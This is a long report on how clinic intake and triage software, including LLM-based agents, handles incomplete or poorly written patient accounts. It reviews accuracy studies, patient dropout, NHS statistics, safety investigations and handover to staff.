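Intake software that also rates urgency has to do so from an account that may have gaps because the patient ticked the nearest option, stopped halfway or said a word the software misheard. How much a gap matters depends partly on how the software reaches its decision.

### Rules, probabilities and language models

A rule-based symptom checker consists of questions and if-then rules. The patient picks a complaint, the program asks the questions for that complaint, and each answer leads to another question or to a disposition. The same answers always produce the same advice, so a clinic can trace a bad result to the rule that caused it. But a symptom counts only if the program asks about it, and the designers have to decide how to treat a skipped question. If they treat a blank as "no", a patient who skips the chest pain question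 because they don't understand it will get the same advice as if they had answered "no".

Other checkers estimate how likely an emergency is and compare the estimate with a threshold. Suppose the designers consider missing an emergency 20 times as harmful as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. If the chance of an emergency is p, the expected harm is 20p for keeping the patient at home and 1 − p for sending them to hospital. Hospital is the better choice when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

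Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3% of people Doreen's age who report indigestion are having an emergency. The pain spreads to the arm in 40% of the emergencies and 8% of the other cases. If Doreen answers that her pain spreads, her estimated chance of an emergency rises to 13% and the program sends her to hospital. If she answers no, it falls to 2%. If she skips the question, it stays at 3%, which is also below the threshold. If her pain does spread but she skips the question, a program that handles the blank correctly can still give her the wrong advice unless it asks again.

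An LLM generates a reply from the patient's words, the developer's instructions and patterns in its training text. It has no fixed questions or visible threshold unless the developer adds them. When a fact is missing, the reply may include a question about it, rely on an assumed answer, or give conditional advice, such as calling an ambulance if the pain spreads. Developers can instruct the model to be more cautious. *Script Gap* (2025), a study of triage messages in Indian languages, includes a prompt telling the model to prefer "emergency" to "insufficient information" when in doubt, which works much like lowering a threshold.

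A newer approach uses models that assign a probability to each triage category instead of writing a reply. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 of them. The best rated 72.1% of 233 invented cases correctly and agreed with an existing triage algorithm on 56.1% of 10,000 real ones. The models did better at spotting emergencies early, using only a patient's basic details, main complaint, risk factors and answers about red flags. The best model would rank a random emergency above a random non-emergency about 87% of the time. With a 5% error margin, it could determine whether there was an emergency for about half of users. Software using this approach could stop questioning those users early and use its remaining questions on everyone else.

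### The same chest pain in two messages

Suppose Doreen's pain does spread to her arm. In a full account, she might write that she is 79, that she woke at seven with a tight feeling across her chest, that it has gone into her left arm, and that she is sweating and feels sick. In a short one, she might type "tite chest feel abit sick think its somthing i ate".

A rule-based checker that works from buttons would not use either text. Someone who can write the full account would probably find "chest pain" in the list, answer yes to the question about the arm and get advice to call an ambulance. Someone who can write only the short account is more likely to tick "indigestion", as Doreen did before, and then answer questions about heartburn and bloating. Her arm would come up only if the designers had also put a question about chest pain in the indigestion section. A program that searches free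 text for set phrases might also miss the problem, because "tite chest" does not match "tight chest".

An LLM would have little trouble with the spelling. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) describes LLMs as better than earlier language software at handling typos, although they still need careful instructions. The short message is a larger problem because it leaves out her age, her arm and the sweating, and includes a harmless explanation. A cautious model might still send her to hospital because of the tight chest, while another might suggest an antacid and rest. Software with access to her medical record can at least fill in her age.

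In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for chatbot triage, the right advice changes as the patient reveals more. For a vague message, the best reply may be a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning rather than a long answer mixing self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up. In Doreen's case, the agent would ask whether the pain spreads and whether she is sweating, and tell her to call an ambulance if so.

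One more answer could then make the short message as useful as the full one, if the model gives the new fact enough weight. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that in multi-stage triage, models keep relying on the patient's first complaint and don't properly account for later evidence. If intake agents do the same, "something I ate" could keep influencing Doreen's rating after she mentions her arm.

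### Symptom checkers before LLMs

Olsen, in *Study: Symptom checkers' diagnostic, triage accuracy is low*, describes a review of ten studies that found symptom checkers were often wrong. The studies covered 48 programs, and half of the studies used real patients while the other half used simulated cases. The programs recommended the right level of care in 49% to 90% of cases and listed the correct diagnosis first in 19% to 38%. Two of the three studies that looked separately at emergencies found that the programs handled them better than other cases. A study of eye problems found the opposite, with 39% of emergencies triaged correctly compared with 88% of non-urgent cases.

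Designers have usually preferred false alarms to missed emergencies. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed studies published up to the end of 2025 and reached the same conclusion about symptom checkers for patients. They also projected that, per 10,000 visits, emergency department staff using AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but respond to 45 to 120 more false alarms, or roughly three or four for each extra patient found. The projection depends heavily on its assumptions. In the Finnish usability test, over-triage occurred instead because people ticked symptoms they only partly understood.

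### The Oxford trial

None of these accuracy figures measures how well people do when they use the software themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people deciding at home what to do about symptoms, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the NHS website. Each participant worked through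 up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition on its own, how often it did so while chatting with a participant, and what participants concluded afterwards.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
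| Model named one during a chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right disposition | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Tested alone, the three models on average identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the correct disposition in 56.3%. Participants who used an LLM were no better than the control group at choosing a disposition, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and was also more likely to name a serious one. All four groups tended to underestimate urgency.

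In conversations with participants, the models named a relevant condition 69% of the time on average, about 26 percentage points less often than when they were given the scenario directly. Participants named one in their own answers less often still, by at least another 34 points. These two drops have different causes, and a clinic would need different remedies for them.

Some participants told the model too little. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

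Two participants described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A clinician would probably have asked how the headache started, since sudden onset is a well-known red flag.

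Some of the loss came from the replies. Two focused on a minor term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and replies in one conversation recommended both a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number to someone in the UK. Some participants noticed such mistakes and steered the conversation back.

Participants did not always take up a model's correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some seem to have relied on how the model came across, and one explained that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

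In clinic intake, this second loss depends on who receives the result. If the software sends advice to the patient, as a stand-alone symptom checker does, the patient has to pick the right answer out of a long reply alone. Sending the rating to staff instead removes that step for the patient. Either system can produce a wrong result when the patient leaves something out.

The trial may understate the difficulty for older and low-literacy patients. Participants regularly used an online research platform, and they had the scenario in writing, so they could copy details that a real patient would have to notice and remember. But real patients know their own bodies and may be more motivated than participants paid £2.25 to act out an illness. The sample matched the UK adult population on demographics, but the article gives no results by age or education. Its supplement tests whether education,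 English fluency and internet habits affected the comparison. The researchers did not list reading or health literacy among the things they asked about.

### What tests of 2026 systems found

The three models in the trial are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would do any better with them. The main tests of 2026 systems have mostly used written cases, so they measure how a model handles a given account but not how good an account patients give.

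Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, in January 2026, the month it launched. They wrote 60 cases, each with and without details such as the patient's race or difficulty in reaching care, and collected 960 responses. The tool had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department.

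The system under-triaged 33 of 64 responses (52%) about emergencies that were still developing: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It made no such errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta). In the opinion piece *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) similarly criticises AI triage that can identify someone at risk of a heart attack but fails a woman who describes herself as "just off". Many older patients describe serious illness in that way.

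Missing measurements had the opposite effect in mild cases. When patients could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health over-triaged them in 34% of responses when it had test results, vital signs or examination findings, and in 95% when it did not. Patients at home rarely have those measurements.

The 52% figure has not held up well. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They concentrated on the four written emergencies behind the figure and varied how the patient's message was worded and how the model had to answer:

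| Patient's message | Model's answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Structured, as in the original test | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

All the free-text answers counted as under-triage were categorized as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Most of them actually told the patient to see someone the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Other models had categorized the answers under instructions to score the main recommendation, which left out the warning. The doctor who checked a sample of 23 free-text answers rated 20 as safe and sometimes disagreed with the original test's answers.

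The difference between 50% and 21% still matters to a clinic, because its queue needs categories too. If one program writes the advice and another converts it to "routine" or "urgent", the conversion can cause under-triage even when the advice was sound. A supplier should test the category that reaches the queue as well as the text the patient reads.

Some chatbots avoid missing emergencies by rating far too many people as urgent. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each system 112 mental health messages, of which 28 were emergencies. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, recognised all 28, but they rated only 42% to 46% of the messages correctly, mostly because they rated messages as too urgent. Because the test included only 28 emergencies, a model with a perfect score could still miss up to about one emergency in eight.

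### Hesitant, informal and misspelled messages

Everyday wording seems to do little harm if the message includes the facts. In tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, models that had to answer with one letter were right on 84.4% of patient-style messages and 81.8% of the structured originals. Missing facts mattered more. When models answered patient-style messages in free text, they were right on 84.7% of cases that included measurements and 72.6% of cases with only symptoms and history.

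To make those patient-style messages, the researchers told an LLM to rewrite each case without adding or removing any facts. A doctor then compared the rewrites with the originals and found that eight of the 60 had changed the urgency or the content, including four that had softened the signs of urgency. The researchers replaced all eight before the test. An intake agent that summarises a patient's account for staff does a similar job, but there may be nobody to compare its summary with the original.

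An unsure tone can lead a model to recommend more care or less. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models with doctors on real patient questions, including some rewritten to sound less certain. One message described stomach pain after a spicy lunch. All five models judged that the patient needed no further medical resources, but all five changed their answer when the message sounded unsure. Another patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week and asked whether the treatment was the cause. When that message sounded unsure, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit, although most of the doctors gave the same answer to both versions. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens. Still, a patient who lacks confidence in writing may well sound unsure about a serious symptom.

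Playing symptoms down has clearer effects. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave some cases an extra sentence that played down the symptoms. Where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, this sentence raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the shift was towards less urgent care. The extra sentence made no significant difference in urgent cases with one right answer. Doreen's "something I ate" would therefore be most likely to matter when her symptoms were already ambiguous.

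Spelling and script can affect the urgency rating even when the model interprets the message correctly. Many people type Indian languages in Roman letters with improvised spelling. *Script Gap* gives the example of a patient with stomach pain and fever three days after bowel surgery, which is an emergency. The model interpreted the message correctly in both the language's own script and Roman letters, but its triage differed between the two. The study covers messages about mothers and newborn babies, so the result may not apply to older patients writing in English.

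None of these experiments used messages written by people with low literacy. Their messages probably combine problems that researchers have tested separately, such as missing facts, unusual spelling and an uncertain tone.

### Two favourable studies with patients

Conversational agents have done well when they prepare patients for an appointment that is already booked. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical agent AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston in 2025. Patients typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. It asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had gathered so they could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

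Of the 114 patients who started, 100 completed the conversation. A doctor watched each conversation live and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules. Three times the doctor added or corrected something, for instance when AMIE placed a past operation in the future. Among 98 patients who went on to their appointment, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90%, and its first suggestion was right for 56%. Doctors who did not know the source rated its diagnoses and plans as similar in quality to those of the clinic's own staff, though less practical and cost-effective.

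The interview may also have brought out concerns that booking missed. Two patients had to leave the study because one wanted to discuss a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, both topics the study excluded. Neither was the reason on the patient's record. A free conversation let them raise these concerns, which a list of symptoms might not have done.

AMIE did not have to rate urgency for people who might need an ambulance, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. The study also selected patients who were likely to manage, requiring English as their main language, an active account on the clinic's online portal and a laptop or other non-phone device. Of these patients, 51% were under 50 and 39% were 50 or over, while people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took a long time because they typed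 slowly and had long medication lists. The researchers think technical barriers would be more common without these entry requirements.

The second study was larger but less directly about intake. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) offered US users of the Google Health app help with preparing for a visit. Some got an agent that gathered background, explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. Others got the same model with minimal instructions. In surveys immediately after the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the structured agent said they felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others.

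Since both groups used the same model, the difference came from how the developers organised the conversation. That supports giving intake agents a fixed set of things to find out, although this agent was not meant to take a full history. Clinicians rated the two versions as similarly safe. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with patients' opinions of the same conversations, so patient satisfaction does not indicate whether the advice was good.

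The 802 participants had an average age of 50.5. People aged 65 and over were more likely than younger adults to feel confident about making the most of their visit, although the researchers treat this as a finding to test further. Participants completed all the steps in 57.7% of conversations. The researchers did not collect data on education. They think their participants were probably more health literate than the average patient, since they were active users of a health app who had chosen to join a study.

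### Understanding and following the advice

Correct triage advice helps only if the patient understands and acts on it. Koch, Steffen and colleagues (2024), in *An interface between ehealth, health literacy and health-related behavior*, interviewed 15 users of the symptom checker Ada and concluded that such programs rely heavily on users' health literacy at every stage. Users combined the app's output with their own experience and other people's advice before deciding what to do.

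Reviewing earlier research, Koch and colleagues note that users are more inclined to follow advice to wait and see than other advice. If so, mistaken reassurance is more likely to cause harm than a mistaken instruction to go to hospital. Some patients will ignore the instruction, but many will accept the reassurance, especially if they were already reluctant to bother a doctor.

Some evidence suggests that the advice improves decisions. Xi (2026), in the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of what patients intended to do and what care they then sought. Using an AI symptom assessment reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use health services more appropriately. The Oxford trial found no such benefit, but its control group could search the web, and its participants had no real symptoms.

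Conditional advice is particularly difficult for patients who read poorly. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of free-text answers made the next step depend on information the model did not have, such as a blood sugar reading or whether the tightness came back within four hours. Such advice leaves the patient to finish the triage, which is reasonable if they can read the condition, check it and remember it. If Doreen reads "call an ambulance if the pain radiates" and does not know what "radiates" means, she cannot tell whether to call an ambulance or stay at home. An agent that asks whether the pain has moved into her arm, then gives one instruction based on her answer, would leave her much less to work out.

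### Results by age and literacy

The studies of people using these tools say little about the patients most likely to struggle.

| Study | Participants | Age | Education or health literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 UK adults | Matched to the UK adult population | Asked about education, but the article gives no results by it |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 98 Boston patients analysed | 39% aged 50 or over | 55% rated their own health literacy as high |
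| Tan and colleagues | 802 US adults | Average 50.5 | Education not collected |
| Koch and colleagues | 15 Ada users in Germany | 12 under 45 | 12 had the school certificate required for university |

None of these studies compares triage accuracy between people with low literacy and everyone else. The Boston study came closest to measuring health literacy, by asking patients how confident they were at filling out medical forms. At the Melbourne cancer hospital, self-ratings of that kind missed many of the patients who failed a knowledge test.

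It is therefore unclear whether LLMs narrow or widen the gap between patients who write well and patients who do not. LLMs tolerate bad spelling and can ask follow-up questions, which should help patients who write poorly. But they are also sensitive to missing facts and hesitant wording, which probably hurts the same patients. Test cases cannot settle the question, because doctors or other LLMs usually write them and include facts that a patient might have left out.

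## Counting the patients who give up

Most accuracy figures for triage software cover only completed cases. They leave out patients who never start or who quit halfway, even those having a heart attack. A clinic has to count them to estimate how many of its urgent patients the software will find.

### From accuracy to patients found

Let D be the share of a clinic's urgent patients whom the clinic identifies as urgent. Then:

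D = r·c·s + (1 − r·c)·f

Here r is the share of patients who reach the system, c is the share of those who complete it, and s is the share of completed urgent cases that the software flags correctly. Of the patients who never reach the system or leave it early, a share f reach a member of staff through the fallback route.

Suppose r = 0.80, c = 0.70 and s = 0.90. These values are illustrative and do not come from any clinic. Out of 100 urgent patients, 80 reach the system, 56 finish and the software flags about 50. With no fallback, D is 50%, although the supplier can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. A fallback that catches half of the 44 patients who do not finish (f = 0.5) raises D to 72%, and one that catches nine in ten (f = 0.9) raises it to 90%.

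Perfect software would make less difference. With s = 1 and no fallback, D is only 56%, because the software cannot flag patients who give up.

According to the formula, persuading more patients to finish helps only when s is greater than f, because each extra patient who completes the process has a chance s of being found instead of a chance f. When both are 0.9, D is 90% whatever the completion rate. If a patient is likely to confuse the software but would do well with a receptionist, encouraging them to finish the form makes a missed emergency more likely.

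The formula doesn't account for the wrongly rated cases that staff will catch when they read every request. If they caught half of the five or six cases that the software rates wrongly in the example, D would rise by about three percentage points. The formula also ignores over-triage, so software that flagged everyone as urgent would get a perfect s while giving the staff too many false alarms.

### Why one accuracy figure hides the patients who struggle

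The example uses one value of s for everybody, but s is probably lower for patients who struggle. They are more likely to tick the nearest option, misunderstand a question or leave out the fact that makes their case urgent. They are also less likely to start or finish, so the accuracy figure includes few of them. The next table, again with invented numbers, splits 100 urgent patients into two groups.

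| | Manage easily | Struggle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reach the system | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Complete it | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Flagged correctly | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Accuracy on completed cases | 95% | 75% | 94% |
| Urgent patients found, with no fallback | 71% | 15% | 60% |

The clinic would see 94% accuracy on completed cases while the system missed 17 of the 20 patients who struggle. If a better design let 12 of the 20 finish, and the software flagged nine of them as urgent, the clinic would find 66 urgent patients instead of 60. Accuracy on completed cases would fall to 92%, so a clinic that judged the redesign by accuracy alone would reject it.

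In the Google visit-preparation trial, clinicians rated only the conversations that patients finished, and gave good safety ratings to more than 90% of them. Tan and colleagues warn that these ratings may be too favourable if people left because the agent repeated its questions or ignored their concerns. Dropout was similar for both versions of the agent, so it probably did not distort the comparison between them.

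Only 1,656 of the 5,960 people who agreed to take part started using the tool. The researchers then removed 835 of the 1,957 conversations because they were empty or had nothing to do with health. Some of the empty conversations presumably came from people who opened the tool and left, and a clinic would need to know about them.

Small studies can account for every patient who doesn't finish, as Brodeur and colleagues do for the Boston trial of AMIE. Two patients raised excluded topics, seven had technical problems or departed from the study's procedures, and five ran into system failures. A doctor watched each conversation in the trial, which would not happen in an ordinary clinic.

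People can drop out of long questionnaires gradually. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) describes a survey of women in India who read poorly. Completion reached 68% with a voice agent on the web and 74% with one on the phone, both higher than with paper or ordinary web forms. Dropout built up through the survey rather than clustering at one awkward question. If, for example, 2% of the remaining patients leave at each question, 74% will finish a form with 15 questions and 55% will finish one with 30. Cutting questions may therefore help more than rewording the worst one. However, other differences between the groups could have affected completion, and patients seeking care may behave differently from people answering a survey.

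### What official figures count as success

An AI phone receptionist answers every call immediately, so a practice that measured only how many calls it answered, and how quickly, would get a perfect result even if every caller hung up at the first question. Official English statistics have similar gaps.

NHS England's *Cloud Based Telephony Data in General Practice, August 2026* (2026), which covers 86% of GP practices, counts 89.6% of calls as "dealt with". That total is made up of the 57.7% that staff answered, the 6.6% that ended with the caller requesting a call back, and the 25.3% that ended in the recorded menu before the caller joined the queue. The last group came to nearly seven million calls in a month.

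NHS England's *Cloud Based Telephony in General Practice* defines these calls to include those from people who press a button for another service and those from people who hang up after hearing a message. Some callers will have got what they wanted, such as confirmation of an appointment, but others will have given up after being told to go online. If David, the 73-year-old with no computer, had hung up during his practice's long message about online triage, his call would have counted as dealt with. The definitions do not mention AI receptionists, so it is unclear how to classify a call that a patient abandons while speaking to one.

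NHS 111, England's urgent-care helpline, reports much lower abandonment, at 3% for the year in *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (NHS England, 2026). But it counts a call as abandoned only if the caller hangs up after the recorded menu, according to NHS England's (2026) statistics for March 2026. About 696,000 calls were neither answered nor counted as abandoned, which is more than the number counted as abandoned.

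The table compares these figures with those for two online services.

| Service | Total | Officially abandoned | Not in that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP phone lines, August 2026 | 27.2 million calls | 2.8 million (10.4%) | 6.9 million calls that ended in the recorded menu |
| NHS 111 by phone, 2025/26 | 19.9 million calls | 613,700 (3%) | About 696,000 calls neither answered nor abandoned |
| NHS 111 online, 2023/24 | 7.9 million triages started | 596,100 (7.6%) | 17.4 million website sessions in which no triage started |
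| GP online forms, July 2026 | 9.5 million forms submitted | No figure | Every form started but not sent |

NHS England's *111 online 2023/24* (2024) reports that the site told 11% of the people who completed a triage to call an ambulance. If the same share of those who abandoned it needed one, that would be about 65,000 people in a year. The true number can't be worked out from the published figures. It could be much lower, since some people will have left because they felt better or had already dialled 999, or it could be higher if very ill people find it harder to finish.

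There is no figure for how many patients start an online request to a GP. NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026) counts requests only once patients submit them, so it omits forms they left half-finished or filled in but never sent.

Not everyone who leaves should be counted as a failure. *Evaluation of a Digital Consultation and Self-Care Advice Tool in Primary Care* describes a Scottish pilot of the eConsult form in which, on average, about 30% of visits to the site ended in a request. At three practices, between 39% and 46% did. The researchers suggest that practices with lower rates may have promoted the site as a source of self-help advice. A patient who reads that a cold needs no appointment and closes the page has been well served, but the log would look the same if the patient had got stuck.

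None of the four official counts is broken down by age, and the GP phone data could not be, because they contain nothing about who is calling. Hospital figures can be equally limited. In *Outpatient Check-In Using an Online Portal*, 48.3% of patients completed a digital questionnaire before their appointment. Those who did were 63 on average, but that average alone does not show whether older patients dropped out more often. The clearest comparison by age remains the Stockholm chest-pain study, in which patients aged 70 and over were about a third as likely to finish as younger ones.

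### Incidents that nobody reports

Even if clinics do not count the patients who give up, reports of harm might reveal them. The fullest attempt to look for such harm in England is *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* (2024), by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), the country's official investigator of risks to patients.

The investigators searched the national database of serious incidents and coroners' reports, visited practices and held four focus groups with 35 patients. They also spoke to staff from 16 practices or groups of practices, the local NHS boards for seven regions and five software developers. They did not carry out a systematic review of research.

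The database held very little from general practice:

| Year | Serious incidents, all NHS care | From general practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,983 | 219 (1.2%) |
| 2022 | 18,291 | 169 (0.9%) |
| 2023 | 13,596 | 81 (0.6%) |

A text search found 18 incidents involving remote care of any kind, including phone calls. Yet most patients meet the NHS in general practice, and staff at the practices HSSIB visited described cases in which online tools had harmed patients or could have. They acknowledged that they did not always report these cases.

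Incident reports may be scarce because harm is rare or because staff do not hear about it. In *General Practitioners*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Kinnock (2024) called incidents involving online consultation tools "very rare". He may be right about harm after a request arrives, because some GPs told the investigators that they did not trust the forms and insisted on speaking to or seeing every patient. But incident reports depend on staff noticing a problem. When a patient gives up on a form and gets worse at home, staff may never learn that the patient tried to fill it in. A patient who registers with another practice, like the woman who could not get past EMMA after her stroke, need not file a complaint.

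The investigation also cannot show how common harm is, because its evidence comes from people who agreed to talk and because HSSIB set out to examine risks. HSSIB did acknowledge benefits, including better access for shift workers and carers.

### A delayed cancer diagnosis

One of the few incidents in the database shows how a request can go wrong even when the patient completes it. A patient went to a GP practice, worried that a skin problem was cancer. Staff said the patient had to fill in an online request, and the patient did so, mentioning a previous skin cancer. Administrative staff sorted the request the next day, and a GP phoned and made a non-urgent referral to a skin specialist. The referral was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected at that point.

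The problem got worse while the patient was waiting for the specialist, and the patient sent a second online request. In it, the patient described signs of a more aggressive cancer but did not repeat the history of skin cancer. Administrative staff assumed the patient was already being followed up and marked the request as routine. Two weeks later a GP saw the patient, suspected the more aggressive cancer and made an urgent referral. The patient needed complex surgery.

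The practice's statistics would show two completed requests. The patient reached the system and completed it both times, so the failure was in the formula's s, although people did the rating here. The local investigator told HSSIB that the causes included the form's questions, how it displayed earlier contacts and medical history, and how the practice had fitted it into its other work. A form that showed staff the first request beside the second might have prevented the mistake. At other practices, the investigators saw several cases in which staff had copied a request into the wrong patient's notes.

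HSSIB did not investigate the cancer case itself, and its account does not give the patient's age or any sign of difficulty with reading. A patient who writes confidently could also have assumed that the practice would remember the first request.

### What coroners have found

In England and Wales, coroners must send reports to organisations that could prevent similar deaths. HSSIB found seven such reports, on deaths between 2018 and 2023, that raised concerns about remote care, online requests or consultations. There may well be more. *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports* explains that the website holding the reports is poorly indexed, that about 70% of the reports have no category label, and that many are scanned images, which a text search cannot read.

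In *Allan Hamilton*, Mutch (2024), the senior coroner for South Manchester, gives the clearest account of a written request that nobody acted on. On 14 November 2023, Hamilton emailed his GP practice to say he was having difficulty breathing and to ask for advice. The practice replied on 17 November, asking whether he still needed an appointment. Two days later he was found unresponsive at home, and a post-mortem showed he had died of pneumonia. The coroner concluded that he would probably not have died that day if he had seen a doctor on the 14th. The practice had no system for tracking emails and no clear way of sorting them by urgency.

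The company that runs the practice disputes part of this. In The Pike Practice's *SSP Response to Regulation 28* (2024), it says that it never encouraged patients to email about medical problems, that it had a proper system for online forms and phone calls, and that Hamilton should have rung the practice or the emergency services. It accepts that staff read the email a day later than its 48-hour target.

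Hamilton would have received an automatic reply in which the practice promised an answer within 48 hours, gave a phone number to ring if none came and asked patients to use the online form for appointments. The reply did not mention emergencies. The practice has since added a warning in capitals to call 999 for shortness of breath or chest pain, and it now audits its response times every month.

This case involved an ordinary inbox, so it is not evidence about triage software. It does show that any fallback can fail because patients use whichever route they can find, including ones the clinic does not think of as routes. In the practice's view, Hamilton had not asked for medical help in the proper way, but he had no particular reason to know that.

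### Where people go instead

Some patients who give up on one route try another. *Patients' Use of e-Consultations as an Alternative to Other General Practitioner Services* reports a survey of 13,011 people in Norway who had sent their GP an online request and were asked what they would otherwise have done. About 45% would have booked an in-person appointment, another 45% would have contacted the front desk, 4.7% would have waited or looked for information online, and 2.5% would have gone to an out-of-hours service.

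These reassuring results come from patients who used the form successfully, and only 14% of their requests concerned something that worried them. Patients who cannot use the form are likely to find the alternatives harder too. Participants in HSSIB's focus groups who could not use online tools described asking someone else to fill in the form, going to an emergency department or going without care.

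A form completed by a patient's daughter is counted like any other request. Hospital records show an emergency visit but don't link it to the failed attempt. HSSIB's investigators watched one patient's family try several routes to care in one morning. A father came home from a night shift to find his son unwell. He tried the practice's online form, which had closed, and could not get through by phone, so he went to the surgery at half past nine. The receptionist first directed him back to the online form, then told him there were no appointments left and that he should call 111.

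In national statistics, that morning could appear as a missed call or two and a new call to 111, with nothing to show that they concerned the same child. The 2026/27 contract makes explicit that the rule on keeping forms open also bars caps on requests, according to Pulse Today. Doctors' representatives object that unlimited requests are unsafe. Practices that used caps had told HSSIB much the same, because an unread request may contain an emergency. Lifting a cap raises r, but s will get worse if staff cannot read what arrives.

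Patients who go without care are the hardest to find. Several people told the investigators that they had not sought advice when they needed it, partly because they believed that phone and face-to-face appointments no longer existed. One patient, quoted from Age UK research, wrote, "I don't seek advice and just hope minor conditions just go away". Others said they knew of people who had stayed away with potentially serious conditions. This evidence is second-hand but worrying. Some patients had felt humiliated or embarrassed when they tried the tools, and said this made them less willing to try again. One failed attempt may therefore make a patient less likely to get in touch about the next illness.

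### How the recommendations were answered

HSSIB formally recommended that NHS England evaluate the safety risks of online consultation tools and that it make sure integrated care boards support practices in choosing and introducing them.

On the first, HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety* records NHS England's reply that it recognised the value of such an evaluation but "is not funded" to carry one out directly. NHS England promised instead to revise its safety training and standards, set up a process for reviewing products already in use and explore, by autumn 2025, ways to get an evaluation done. It had also re-examined how it approved one of the tools and judged the process robust by its current procedures. That kind of check covers the product's paperwork and does not involve counting the patients who could not use it.

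The reply to the second recommendation, also in HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, lists a new framework for assessing NHS organisations and a support programme for the bodies that commission GP services. Both replies warn that the government's decision to abolish NHS England might affect the plans.

In his answer to Parliament, Kinnock pointed to guidance on introducing digital services, which he said was in line with the recommendations. NHS England had issued that guidance in May 2024, before the investigation reported. Pulse Today reports that the 2026/27 contract also obliges practices to share "timely" data on online consultations. But the figures published for July 2026 still include only the forms that patients managed to send.

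## Handing over to a member of staff

Patients who cannot get through an automated system need a way to reach a member of staff. This handover can fail if the software does not recognise that the patient needs a person, if nobody picks up, or if the patient has to explain everything again to a receptionist who does not know why the call was transferred. The clearest accounts of these failures come from surgeries in South Yorkshire that put an AI receptionist on their phone lines.

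### Surgeries that kept the system and surgeries that dropped it

Healthwatch Doncaster spent six months asking practice managers, reception staff and patients across South Yorkshire about AI phone receptionists. It also questioned suppliers and drew on complaints from people who had struggled. It does not say how many people it heard from, and it warns that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong. However, it says that more than one person, at more than one surgery, raised each problem it describes. The report is therefore good evidence of how a fallback fails, but not of how often.

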